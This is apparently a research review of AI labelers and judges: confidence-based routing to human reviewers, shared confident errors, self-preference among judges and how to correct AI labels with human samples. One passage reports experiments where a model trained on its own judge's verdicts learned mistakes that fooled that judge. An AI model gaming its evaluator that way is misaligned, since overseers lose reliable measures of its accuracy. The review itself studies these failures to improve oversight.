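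Bachar and colleagues also report large savings, but their cost formula counts each avoided error twice. It excludes the errors that reviewers catch from the missed errors, then subtracts their cost again. Trusting all of GPT-4o mini's answers on the texts would cost $127, or about $0.85 for each of its 150 errors, and a review costs about $0.54. The router escalated 148 cases, so the reviews alone must have cost about $80, yet the reported total is $38. The published figures imply that the reviewers caught about 100 errors and missed 50.

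| | Published formula | Each error counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 50 missed errors | $42 | $42 |
| 148 reviews | $80 | $80 |
| Credit for 100 caught errors | −$85 | none |
| Total, after rounding | $38 | $122 |

The correction reduces the saving from $89 to about $5. With the same correction, routing would have cost about as much as trusting every answer for one of the other six labelers, and more for the remaining five. The researchers also used the uncorrected formula to choose their thresholds. Using the corrected one could fix some of this, because it would have escalated fewer cases.

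But routing could not have saved much at these prices. A review costs 64% as much as an error, so it saves money only when the AI labeler is more than 64% likely to be wrong. About 68% of the cases escalated for GPT-4o mini were errors, which is impressive but only just above the break-even rate. If each error had cost $20, the same 148 reviews would have prevented $2,000 of harm for $80.

The two inconclusive codes may be the most useful part of the design because they call for different responses. If a video's transcript is missing, a senior reviewer may be able to find out what was said. If the policy doesn't cover the video, a reviewer can only guess, so the policy writers should see it. A request to speak as a user's dead mother would also go to the policy writers. Bachar and colleagues show that the codes helped predict errors, but they don't report how often the labelers chose the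 right code.

### Confident errors

If a system sends people only the cases where the AI labeler has low confidence, they can't correct the errors it makes with high confidence, because they never see them. Li and colleagues counted such errors for JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each permitted label and writes no explanation. JEV costs about $0.04 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12 for GPT-6.

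| Task | Verdicts with at least 90% confidence | Wrong | Share of all JEV's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons of replies | 1,155 of 1,500 | 24 (2.1%) | 21% |
| Hard comparisons of replies | 138 of 350 | 9 (6.5%) | 12% |
| Whether evidence supports an answer | 2,491 of 3,000 | 171 (6.9%) | 45% |

Many of the 171 errors in the last row are probably mistakes in the benchmark. When a researcher rechecked a sample of disputed answers, only 10 of JEV's 30 apparent errors remained.

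For comparisons of replies, a 90% confidence threshold would have escalated most of JEV's errors, but it would have worked less well for some stronger judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at least 90% confident in 53% of its errors on the ordinary comparisons and 68% on the hard ones. A more accurate labeler makes fewer errors, but a reviewer who sees only the cases it is unsure about may miss a larger share of those errors.

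Li and colleagues escalated JEV's doubtful cases to GPT-6, not to people. With a threshold fixed in advance, the combined system escalated 31% of 1,610 new pairs. It was right 93.4% of the time and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone, which was right 92.5% of the time. They also tested it on two harder sets of questions, using about 100 labelled pairs from each set to choose the threshold. The system matched GPT-6's accuracy but had to escalate 74% of the pairs.

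These results are good, but mostly for questions with a right answer. They also depended on how the replies were written. On one test, 1.5% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong when the better reply was more elaborate, compared with 7.9% when the worse reply was more elaborate.

### When the models share the error

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether other AI judges would catch JEV's most confident errors. Three judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, assessed the same 84 errors, 12 from each of seven sets of essays, conversations and chatbot answers. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. The researchers estimated that about 50.3% would have done so if the judges' errors had been independent, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label.

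More expensive models from the same three companies repeated almost as many of the errors (94.8%). The three original judges repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by a second model of JEV's type, from Perplexity, compared with an expected 47.9%.

Neither JEV's confidence nor disagreement among models would have led anyone to review these items. Only ten verdicts differed from JEV's, so all four models must have agreed on at least 74 of the 84 errors.

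Some of the errors are open to dispute. Of the 72 that came from sets with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed, so some people may have shared the models' view. The benchmark still recorded one answer as correct, and a developer who relied on the four models would not have learned that people disagreed.

Adding a stronger AI judge helps much more with doubtful cases than with confident errors. In Li and colleagues' results, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors on the hard comparisons, but most of those were verdicts JEV gave with low confidence. Across their three main tasks, JEV gave 2,332 verdicts with 100% confidence, and on all but two of them GPT-6 and JEV were either both right or both wrong.

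A person might well catch errors that all the models share, particularly errors the models learned from similar training data, but only if the system shows that person the cases where those errors occur.

### When a judge's doubts reach nobody

Sometimes the AI judge detects a problem but the system does not act on it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored each test conversation on whether the agent had understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its service. The judge could also write a note about any suspected fault.

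In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 such notes. Of these, 114 described a problem with the customer's cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. The scoring form had no category for such problems, and the judge recorded 113 of them under brand tone. The automatic gate meant to stop a faulty agent checked only whether the agent crashed, failed to answer or broke a fixed technical rule. It didn't use the judge's scores or notes, and it passed all 220 conversations.

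In one conversation, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned having just remembered a dairy allergy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. Evaluating the agent's response requires checking whether the items in the cart contain dairy, but the judge filed the case under brand tone.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate. That would be an easy improvement, but many of the notes may have been false alarms. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the conversations. Two people each checked a sample of 80, and one found defects in only 15, the other in only 9. If every note had stopped the agent, the company might soon have switched the gate off. Sending the notes to a person would have been safer and would have shown how many were right.

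### What reviewers of doubtful cases cannot learn

Suppose a router handles 10,000 replies. It accepts the AI's label on 6,500 and escalates the other 3,500 to human reviewers, who change 700 of the labels. The accepted labels might include 65 errors or 1,300. The reviewers' records would be the same either way, so nobody could tell from them which number is right.

Reviewers changed 20% of the labels they checked, but we can't infer the AI labeler's overall accuracy from that figure because the router picked those cases for being doubtful. Fewer escalations after an update wouldn't prove that the labeler had improved either, since it may have become more accurate or just more confident.

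In an extreme example, the coffee agent's gate flagged nothing in a batch of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Statisticians can often correct for an imperfect test. If a test catches a fifth of all defects and never raises a false alarm, multiplying the number it finds by five gives an estimate of the total. This correction doesn't help when the test finds nothing, because the estimate is then always zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that a gate that flags nothing provides no information about how many defects there are.

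Someone therefore has to judge a random sample of the accepted cases. In the example with 10,000 replies, checking 100 accepted ones at random would find about one error if there were 65 in total, and about 20 if there were 1,300. Detecting smaller differences would take a larger sample.

The same problem affects any later use of the reviewers' labels. Jung and colleagues' guarantee requires people to label the calibration cases regardless of the AI's confidence. If a developer updates the threshold using only escalated cases, the guarantee no longer holds. A second model trained only on escalated cases will have no confident errors in its training data, so it may never learn to predict them.

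### Cases that need a person at any confidence

A confidence score estimates how likely the AI's label is to match the label people would give. This is the wrong test when people are asked because they have the authority to decide. If an AI labeler is 99% confident that a representative panel would let the chatbot speak as the woman's dead mother, a router will accept the label and the panel will never see the case. As AI labelers improve, routing by confidence will send fewer such cases to people.

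These cases need a fixed rule based on what the case is about or what the verdict does. The rule should also specify who decides. A developer might require that requests to imitate a dead person go to its policy staff until they have written a rule for such requests, or that a person look at an account before it is permanently closed. Similarly, the EU's rule on biometric identification applies regardless of the software's confidence.

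The system then has to recognise the cases that a rule covers. This is easy when the rule depends on the action, since the software can detect that it is about to close an account. When the rule depends on the subject, another AI labeler usually has to identify that subject, and it may miss a user who writes "say goodnight to me the way she used to". The developer can set that labeler to flag borderline cases too, and have people check a random sample of the cases it doesn't flag.

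## Do AI judges favour their own kind, and can the bias feed itself?

A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot for grieving users might use one of its own models to judge which replies are better. That model may give higher ratings to replies that resemble what it would have written. Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than other judges do. Family preference is the same tendency towards outputs of related models, such as those from the same developer. Either can distort a comparison between models, and the distortion may grow with each round of training if the developer trains new models on the judge's labels.

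### Why a high win rate proves nothing by itself

An AI judge that prefers its own answers 90% of the time may be biased, or its answers may simply be better. To tell which, a researcher can hold the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with eight models from four developers. Each model answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without knowing who had written them. For each answer, they calculated

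D = r<sub>outside</sub> − r<sub>own</sub>

where r<sub>outside</sub> is the average rank from the seven outside judges and r<sub>own</sub> is the rank from the judge that wrote the answer. If the outside judges put an answer fourth on average and its own judge puts it second, D is 2. The quality of the answer cancels out because every judge ranks the same text.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The ranks in the table follow from the study's win rates and overall averages.

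| Model | Share of rivals its own judge ranked below it | Average rank from its own judge | Average rank from outside judges | Shift (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
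| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest win rate, but the outside judges also rated its answers best, so its shift was only about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Average scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the outside judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher, probably because it marks every model's answers harshly.

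The shift still averaged 1.26 places on 100 questions where the judges ranked answers without first scoring them on the five-criterion rubric, so a preference for a style that suited the rubric does not explain it. Hiding the models' names offers little protection, because the shift fell only slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, on 200 questions where the judges could see which model had written each answer. The shift was positive in every medical specialty, from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine. It was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients.

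Rubrics with more objective criteria don't seem to solve the problem either. Ansari and colleagues cite Pombal, Rei and Martins, who found in 2026 that self-preference persists even when the judge only has to answer yes or no to each criterion.

The smallest shifts in the table are weak evidence of self-preference, because careless judging can produce them too. A judge that ranked the answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. The outside judges put Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at 7.0, so random ranking alone would produce a shift of 2.5 places. Randomness can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the outside judges put its answers near the middle.

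It's also unclear which judges were right, because a review by physicians was unfinished. GPT-5.6 Sol may have identified merits in its answers that seven other judges missed. Alternatively, the same error about a drug could lead a model to recommend the drug when answering and approve the recommendation when judging. That kind of self-preference would matter more to patients than a model's preference for its own style.

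### Do judges favour related models?

In the medical study, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. But one of those two answers was always the judge's own, so this doesn't show that judges favour other models in their family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) never had a judge assess its own answers. Its judges, from four families of older open models, made 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers.

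Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by comparing how much support the same family's answers got from different judges. Support is the share of comparisons won, with ties counting as half. They did not compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, because that difference mostly reflected whose answers were better (its correlation with answer quality was 0.95). By that measure, Qwen's judge looked strongly biased (16 percentage points) and Yi's looked neutral.

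| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Every family did better with its own judge, by 6.7 points on average. To check whether better answers explained this, the researchers controlled for human judgments of some of the same pairs, and the family effect didn't shrink. The Yi result is less convincing than the others. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers almost exactly 50%, which is what a judge choosing at random would give every family, so it may just have been bad at recognising weak answers.

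The judges were unreliable in another way, because swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Awuni and colleagues counted those cases as ties, which removed any family preference in them from the results. The preference was about three times larger in the cases where the order made no difference, but those cases are a selected group and may not be typical.

One likely cause is that judges favour text they find easy to predict. On average, the judges gave about twice the probability to the words in answers from their own model family as to those in answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this to their statistical model, the effect of belonging to the same family fell from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds. In an otherwise even match, that means the answer from the judge's family would win 53% of the time instead of 57%.

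The drop doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. Related models may share standards for a good answer, which would make one model's answers both easier for another to predict and more highly rated by it. Testing whether familiarity itself matters would require making answers more or less predictable while keeping their quality the same.

A judge can also favour a model that was trained on its text. Suppose a developer has a large model write the examples that teach a small one, then asks the large model to judge the result. The small model has learned to write like its judge. Li, Sun and colleagues called this problem "preference leakage" in 2025. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) reports that Li, Sun and colleagues showed that a judge's scores are inflated when it is the model that produced the training text, or shares a lineage or developer with that model. To avoid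 this, a developer needs to know whose text the chatbot learned from, as well as which companies made the chatbot and the judge.

### Weak, missing and reversed preferences

Other studies have found little self-preference, or the opposite. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of answers to which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had given nearly equal scores. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of the pair, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer by another model in similar pairs. Eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, choosing its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others most, choosing its own answers 19% of the time against a baseline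 of 42%.

Seven of the 20 judges were poor at recognising even a clearly better answer, so their results mean little. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than eight percentage points and four favoured others by as much. But this method doesn't check whether outside judges would have made the same choices. If every judge liked LongCat's style more than the two reference models did, LongCat would look biased even if it judged its own answers just as the other judges did. The same problem could make Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly appear biased against its own answers. The medical study avoids this problem by using outside judges for comparison, and it found that both Claude models favoured their own answers.

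*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements, such as events and settings, from the same list of 200. The models then rated their own and one another's selections, and seven of the ten gave their own higher average scores. Two judges gave almost every selection the same few scores. Without those two, the average difference between scores for a judge's own selections and for others' was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, after the researchers controlled for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's strictness. With all ten judges, it was 0.18.

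Chae and colleagues argue that, because the models chose in distinctive ways, judges should have favoured their own selections if familiarity mattered. This seems too strong, because the selections contained no wording by any of the models, and the judges in Awuni and colleagues' study may have responded to familiar wording. Together, the two studies suggest that much of the preference depends on how an answer is written. Chae and colleagues also cite Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer is better.

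Judges scored selections labelled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher than selections labelled as another model's, whoever had made them. In the medical study, though, showing the models' real names slightly reduced self-preference, perhaps because judges didn't connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with themselves. The study didn't test that explanation. A developer who asks a model to review "your previous answer" may therefore get a more favourable review than one who presents the same answer without saying where it came from.

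Even if AI judges do favour their own family of models, this may not change which model comes out best. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used three AI judges to assess how seven models handled risks to children, such as an adult asking for help to win a child's trust. Judges were somewhat lenient towards models from their own family. A response that would otherwise have had a 30% chance of failing had about a 23% chance when the judge came from the same family. But the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 was about five times as large as this effect, and the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

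Apartsin and Aperstein's system, CoEval, also combines verdicts from several developers' models. When they left out judges from the same developer as the model being scored, no score moved by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every ranking stayed the same. That is reassuring, but they ranked only three older models of quite different quality. In another test, two models were only 0.009 apart, so a shift of 0.016 could have changed their order.

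In the medical study, leaving out each model's verdict on itself reverses the order of two models. With all eight judges included, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rank was 4.30 and Claude Sonnet 5's was 4.39. Without the self-verdicts, Sol fell to 4.7 and Sonnet to 4.5. Self-preference is unlikely to hide a large difference between models, but developers often use AI judges to choose between versions that are nearly equal.

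### How a small preference could grow

So far the judge's preference has affected only a comparison. When its labels also train a chatbot, the preference could reinforce itself in five steps:

1. The judge labels pairs of replies and slightly favours one style.
2. The developer trains the chatbot on those labels, and the chatbot uses that style more often.
3. More replies now suit the judge, so it approves of them with greater confidence.
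4. The router takes the higher confidence as a sign of accuracy and escalates fewer cases to people.
5. The next round of labels contains fewer human judgments and favours the style even more.

A simple model shows how much a small bias could grow over repeated training. Suppose a chatbot answers grieving users by offering steps for coping half the time and asking questions the other half. Users like both equally, but the AI judge chooses the coping steps in 55% of comparisons. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of coping steps by 55/45, the odds in the judge's labels. After n rounds, the odds are (55/45)<sup>n</sup>. After five rounds they are 2.73 to 1, so 73% of replies offer coping steps.

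If people with no preference label a random fifth of the comparisons, the favoured style wins 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 50% = 54% of all comparisons.

| Round | All labels from the AI judge | One label in five from people |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 54% |
| 2 | 60% | 58% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 4 | 69% | 66% |
| 5 | 73% | 69% |

The human labels slow the drift but don't stop it. Even if people supplied half of the labels, the share would reach 62%.

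It also matters which comparisons people see. If the judge is confident whenever the two styles compete, the router will send people only pairs in which both replies use the same style. The developer's records could then show people supplying a fifth of all labels, and the share would still reach 73%, because none of those labels would compare the two styles.

A 55% preference is plausible. In Awuni and colleagues' study, judges gave their own family's answers 55.1% support on average, while other judges gave the same answers 48.3%. The least certain assumption is that the preference compounds. It does so only if each round starts from the chatbot the last round produced and training follows the labels closely. A developer who restarts each round from the original model, or limits how far training can move it, would see less drift. The judge might also stop rewarding coping steps once nearly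 every reply contained them.

### What experiments show about the loop

Researchers have observed the second step in experiments where a model trains on its own verdicts. In Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small Qwen3 model answered each school mathematics problem several times, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low.

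After two rounds of training, the share of answers that the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. To find out why, Zhou had the original, untrained judge assess the wrong answers from before and after the first round. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. Since the same judge assessed both sets, the chatbot must have learned to make mistakes that the judge was more likely to accept.

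Training that instead rewarded truly correct answers raised accuracy slightly and did not inflate the judge's verdicts. The training method was otherwise the same, so the judge's labels probably caused the problem.

The effect doesn't always appear. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. There is also less room for the effect when a model is usually right, because the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. For a model that is right 20% of the time, the gap could reach 80 percentage points. When the Qwen3 model was allowed to reason and got about 84% right, the gap was 9 points. On a test of factual questions where it got 89% right, the judge slightly underestimated its accuracy.

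The same thing can happen without any training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and Zhou selected one that its own judge accepted. The judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points above the true success rate when there was one program to choose from, and 59 points above when there were 16. The share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A developer who generates many replies and keeps the judge's favourite therefore also selects for the judge's mistakes.

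These results support the idea that outputs come to suit the judge, but they aren't direct evidence that self-preference grows. The trained answers also fooled judges from other families, as one would expect if the answers had become more plausible in general. The task was to tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas the two-style model assumes that both styles are equally good.

The later steps are inferred. Zhou measured how often the judge accepted answers, and a judge that accepts more answers is not necessarily more confident about each one. If its confidence does rise, a router with a fixed confidence threshold will escalate fewer cases to humans. But neither Zhou's experiments nor the studies of self-preference included a router, so they don't show how quickly human labels would disappear from such a system or whether the developer would notice.

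A developer could test this fairly cheaply by training two copies of a chatbot for several rounds, one with labels from a router and the other with human labels on randomly chosen cases, and having people compare them at the end. If the loop is real, the first chatbot should use the judge's preferred style more often, and its router should escalate fewer cases without any improvement in accuracy.

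### Judges from other families

The simplest remedy is to exclude judges from a model's own family when scoring it. This takes few resources and removes the most direct kind of favouritism. Ansari and colleagues also recommend using judges from several families and reporting each judge's results separately. This is especially relevant in medicine, where OpenAI's models are the most common judges and had the two largest shifts in the study.

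Including every model family equally among the judges doesn't remove the bias, because some judges favour themselves much more than other judges do. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict on itself improved its average rank by nearly 0.4 places, compared with about 0.04 for Qwen 3.8 27B's verdict on itself.

Judges from different families can also share a mistake, as the earlier evidence on confident errors showed. Apartsin and Aperstein tested a common way of combining judges, which gives more weight to those that agree with the rest. It worked well with six judges that scored at random, because their scores didn't agree with any other judge's. But when five bad judges with the same error were combined with four good ones, the method gave all the weight to the bad judges and reversed the ranking.

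Training against several judges at once may even make things worse. Zhou rewarded the Qwen3 model only when judges from three families all accepted its answer. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% before training to 73% afterwards. For a larger judge not used in the training, the share rose from 56% to 85%. Using judges from other families is therefore a better remedy for biased comparisons than for biased training.

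### Changing how the judge decides

For questions with a single right answer, it works much better to have the judge write down its own answer first. When Zhou told the judge to recompute each answer and reject any it was unsure of, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the chatbot's answer throughout. Apparently the judge could do the mathematics, but seeing a plausible answer influenced its working unless it had to write down its own first.

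The method also prevented false progress when the judge's verdicts were used to train the chatbot. The judge had to solve each problem without seeing the chatbot's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the chatbot didn't become more accurate.

Writing a solution first helps only if the judge is good enough to solve the problem. On the coding task, it helped the larger judges but slightly hurt the smallest one, whose own programs were mostly wrong. The method also requires answers that can be matched against the judge's own, and there is no correct reply to the grieving woman. A judge that wrote its own reply to her and then chose the most similar candidate might show more self-preference than before.

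For open-ended replies, a developer can instead split the decision into narrower ones. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better of two answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then went with the majority. Across four judges with strong self-preference, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, though most of the improvement came from one judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%. Asking judges to explain their reasoning before deciding didn't reliably help, and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

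### Human labels the judge did not choose

The remaining remedy is to have people label some cases regardless of the judge's confidence. In the model with two styles, how the developer uses those labels matters a lot. Mixing one random human label in five into the training data only reduced the final share from 73% to 69%. But if people and the judge label the same random pairs, the developer can see that the judge chooses coping steps 55% of the time while people split evenly, and can correct all of the judge's labels for the difference.

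A perfect correction would keep the two styles at 50% each. An imperfect correction that reduced the judge's preference from 55% to 51% would still limit the favoured style to 55% after five rounds. The same human labels are much more useful for measuring the judge's bias than as extra training data.

To make this correction, the developer has to think of comparing the two styles. A difference in tone that nobody has named could drift without anyone looking for it. A general check is to have people compare the latest chatbot's replies with the original's. If the judge prefers the latest chatbot more strongly after every round while people don't, the developer can tell that something has gone wrong before knowing what it is.

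The people must also be free of the judge's preference, but the model only assumes that they are. If they share it, as annotators who like assertive answers might, comparing their labels with the judge's won't reveal the drift. To choose between coping steps and questions, the developer can ask the grieving users themselves, as long as those users see both styles often enough to compare them.

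## How many human labels are still needed, and how should they be collected?

If people label a random sample of cases, a developer can use the difference between their labels and the AI's to correct the results for the other cases. How many human labels this takes depends on how precise the result has to be and how well the AI's labels predict people's.

### Correcting AI labels with a random sample

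Suppose a developer wants to know what share of its chatbot's replies to grieving users are dismissive. An AI labeler marks 12% of 10,000 replies as dismissive. The developer then draws another 200 replies at random and has both people and the AI label them. People mark 40 as dismissive (20%), and the AI marks 30 (15%). The AI's figure is five points lower than people's, so the developer adds five points to the original 12% and gets an estimate of 17%.

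The general rule, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, is:

corrected estimate = average AI label + average of (human label − AI label) in the random sample

The AI's bias enters both terms with opposite signs, so it cancels out on average, whatever its cause. This requires a random sample, so labeling only the escalated cases isn't enough.

The AI labels can improve on the 20% estimate from the human labels alone. The AI marked 15% of the sample as dismissive but only 12% of the other replies, which suggests that the sample happened to include too many dismissive ones. The correction adjusts for this. If people and the AI disagreed on 18 of the 200 replies, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 4.1 points, compared with 5.5 points for the human labels alone. Without the AI, people would have to label about 360 replies to get the same margin of error.

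Uncorrected AI labels can be badly misleading even when they usually match human labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that an AI judge that agrees with human labels 95% of the time can overstate or understate a model's score by up to five points. Because it may overstate one model's score and understate another's, its ranking of two models is certain to be right only if their scores differ by more than ten points, and leading models often differ by one or two.

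The correction usually helps in practice. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested it and a related method called DSL on four sets of short texts in English and German. On average, both came closer to the reference results than a small number of expert labels alone. DSL did better overall, but its performance varied more between datasets.

### How many labels does it take?

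Kim starts from n*, the number of human labels a developer would need without any AI. This number depends on the precision required. If about 20% of replies are dismissive, people would have to label about 250 to estimate that share to within five percentage points, and about 1,540 for two points.

The other important number is R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI's ratings explain. If the AI rates N cases, the number that people also need to rate is

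n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70. With 2,000 AI labels, the developer needs 2,000 × 0.30 / (10 − 0.70), or 65 human labels. If the developer has 100 human labels, 400 AI labels are enough. However many AI labels there are, the developer still needs at least n*(1 − R²) human labels, which is 60 here, because only human labels can show where people and the AI differ.

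The table applies the formula to other values of R², again for a target of 200 human labels.

| R² | Human labels with 400 AI labels | With 2,000 AI labels | With unlimited AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.30 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.50 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.70 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The developer has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and too high an estimate leads to too few human labels. If R² were really 0.50, the 65 human labels and 2,000 AI labels would be equivalent to only about 126 human labels. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low estimate of R². The formula also assumes one human rating per case and treats that rating as correct, so it can't make up for an unreliable panel.

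The savings matter more when each label is expensive. At the $0.083 that Hakimi and colleagues paid per crowdworker label, 200 labels cost about $17, so a developer might as well buy them all. If a lawyer's comparison of two drafts costs $32, using 65 comparisons instead of 200 reduces the cost from $6,400 to $2,080.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a rule for how many human labels AI scores can save when a developer wants to know how much better one version of a chatbot is than another. For each prompt, the developer takes the difference between the two versions' human scores and the difference between their AI scores. With plenty of AI scores, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between these two sets of differences. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25%, and 0.7 saves about 49%. Because the correlation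 is squared, an AI judge can also save labels if it consistently gives higher scores to responses that people score lower.

Raw agreement is a poor predictor of how many human labels an AI labeler saves. A labeler that calls every reply safe saves none, even if most replies are safe and it usually agrees with people. Airbnb's AI judge was 96.5% accurate on whether notes left out a promise made by staff, but its results imply a squared correlation with human labels of only about 0.21, so it would save about a fifth of those labels.

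### When AI can save at most half of the labels

If a developer's newest model is better than any AI available to judge it, AI labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. Dorner and colleagues proved this for yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether an answer is correct. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are good, and A the share of the judge's verdicts that are right. If A is at least 0.5 and no higher than b, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones is at most 0.5. A developer that would otherwise need 200 human labels then needs at least 100, whatever unbiased correction method it uses on a random sample.

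For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 100 of its answers. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. Only half of its 200 rejections are then correct, and the developer still needs people to find that out. The squared correlation is 0.44 in this best case. If the judge instead rejects 50 right answers and accepts 50 wrong ones, the squared correlation falls to 0.20.

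The limit therefore applies whenever the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. A judge that is right 98% of the time, for example, can't save more than half of the human labels needed to evaluate a model that is right 99% of the time. Kim's example, which cuts 200 human labels to 65, assumes a stronger relationship between AI and human ratings than such a judge could have.

Dorner and colleagues measured how many human labels AI labels could save on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. The savings stayed below half unless a leading model judged a much weaker one, and on MMLU they were often far smaller. They were somewhat larger when the judge gave probabilities instead of firm verdicts. The models tested are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so it still applies to newer judges if the models they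 judge have improved just as much.

Savings can be larger when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, AI labels could replace up to three-quarters of the human ones. This may happen when:

- judging is much easier than doing the task, as when the judge only has to check whether a reply includes a helpline number;
- the judge is a leading model and the chatbot is a cheaper, weaker one;
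- the developer has enough data to train a specialised judge.

Dorner and colleagues also warn that a judge's bias can vary widely between models. The correction measured for one version of a chatbot may therefore be wrong for the next, so a developer that releases a version every month has to keep buying human labels.

### Choosing which cases people label

So far people have labelled cases drawn at random from the whole collection, but the developer can often do better by using the AI's scores to organise the sample. In the simplest version, the developer sorts the replies into ten bands by AI score and has people label a random sample from each band, in proportion to its size. If 1,500 of 10,000 replies fall into one band, that band gets 30 of 200 labels. The developer then averages the human labels within each band and combines those averages, weighted by band size, into one estimate.

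Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using three collections of human preferences and 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. People had already labelled every item, so the researchers could hide the labels, reveal only those each method required, and compare the result with the true average. Once they had sorted items into ten bands, the best fixed correction of the kind described above reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. The small gain makes sense because the bands already keep the sample from containing too many replies that the AI rates as dismissive, which is much of what the correction adjusts for.

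A developer can also collect more human labels for the types of case where they are most useful. In one of Kim's examples, there are 500 cases of each of two types, and R² is 0.8 for the first type and 0.3 for the second. Matching the precision of 200 human labels takes at least 94, with 33 for the first type and 61 for the second. Labelling the same share of both types would take about 101, so the saving is modest. Kim finds savings of up to 12.9% when the R² values are 0.8 and 0.1, but barely 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3. A poor split can waste far more labels than the best split saves. Labelling 150 cases of the first type and 45 of the second gives the same precision as the best split but takes more than twice as many labels.

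Liu and colleagues found a similar risk when they used AI scores to decide how many human labels each band should get. This sometimes helped a lot. But if the AI gives confident scores to replies that people disagree about, those replies get too few labels and the estimate gets worse.

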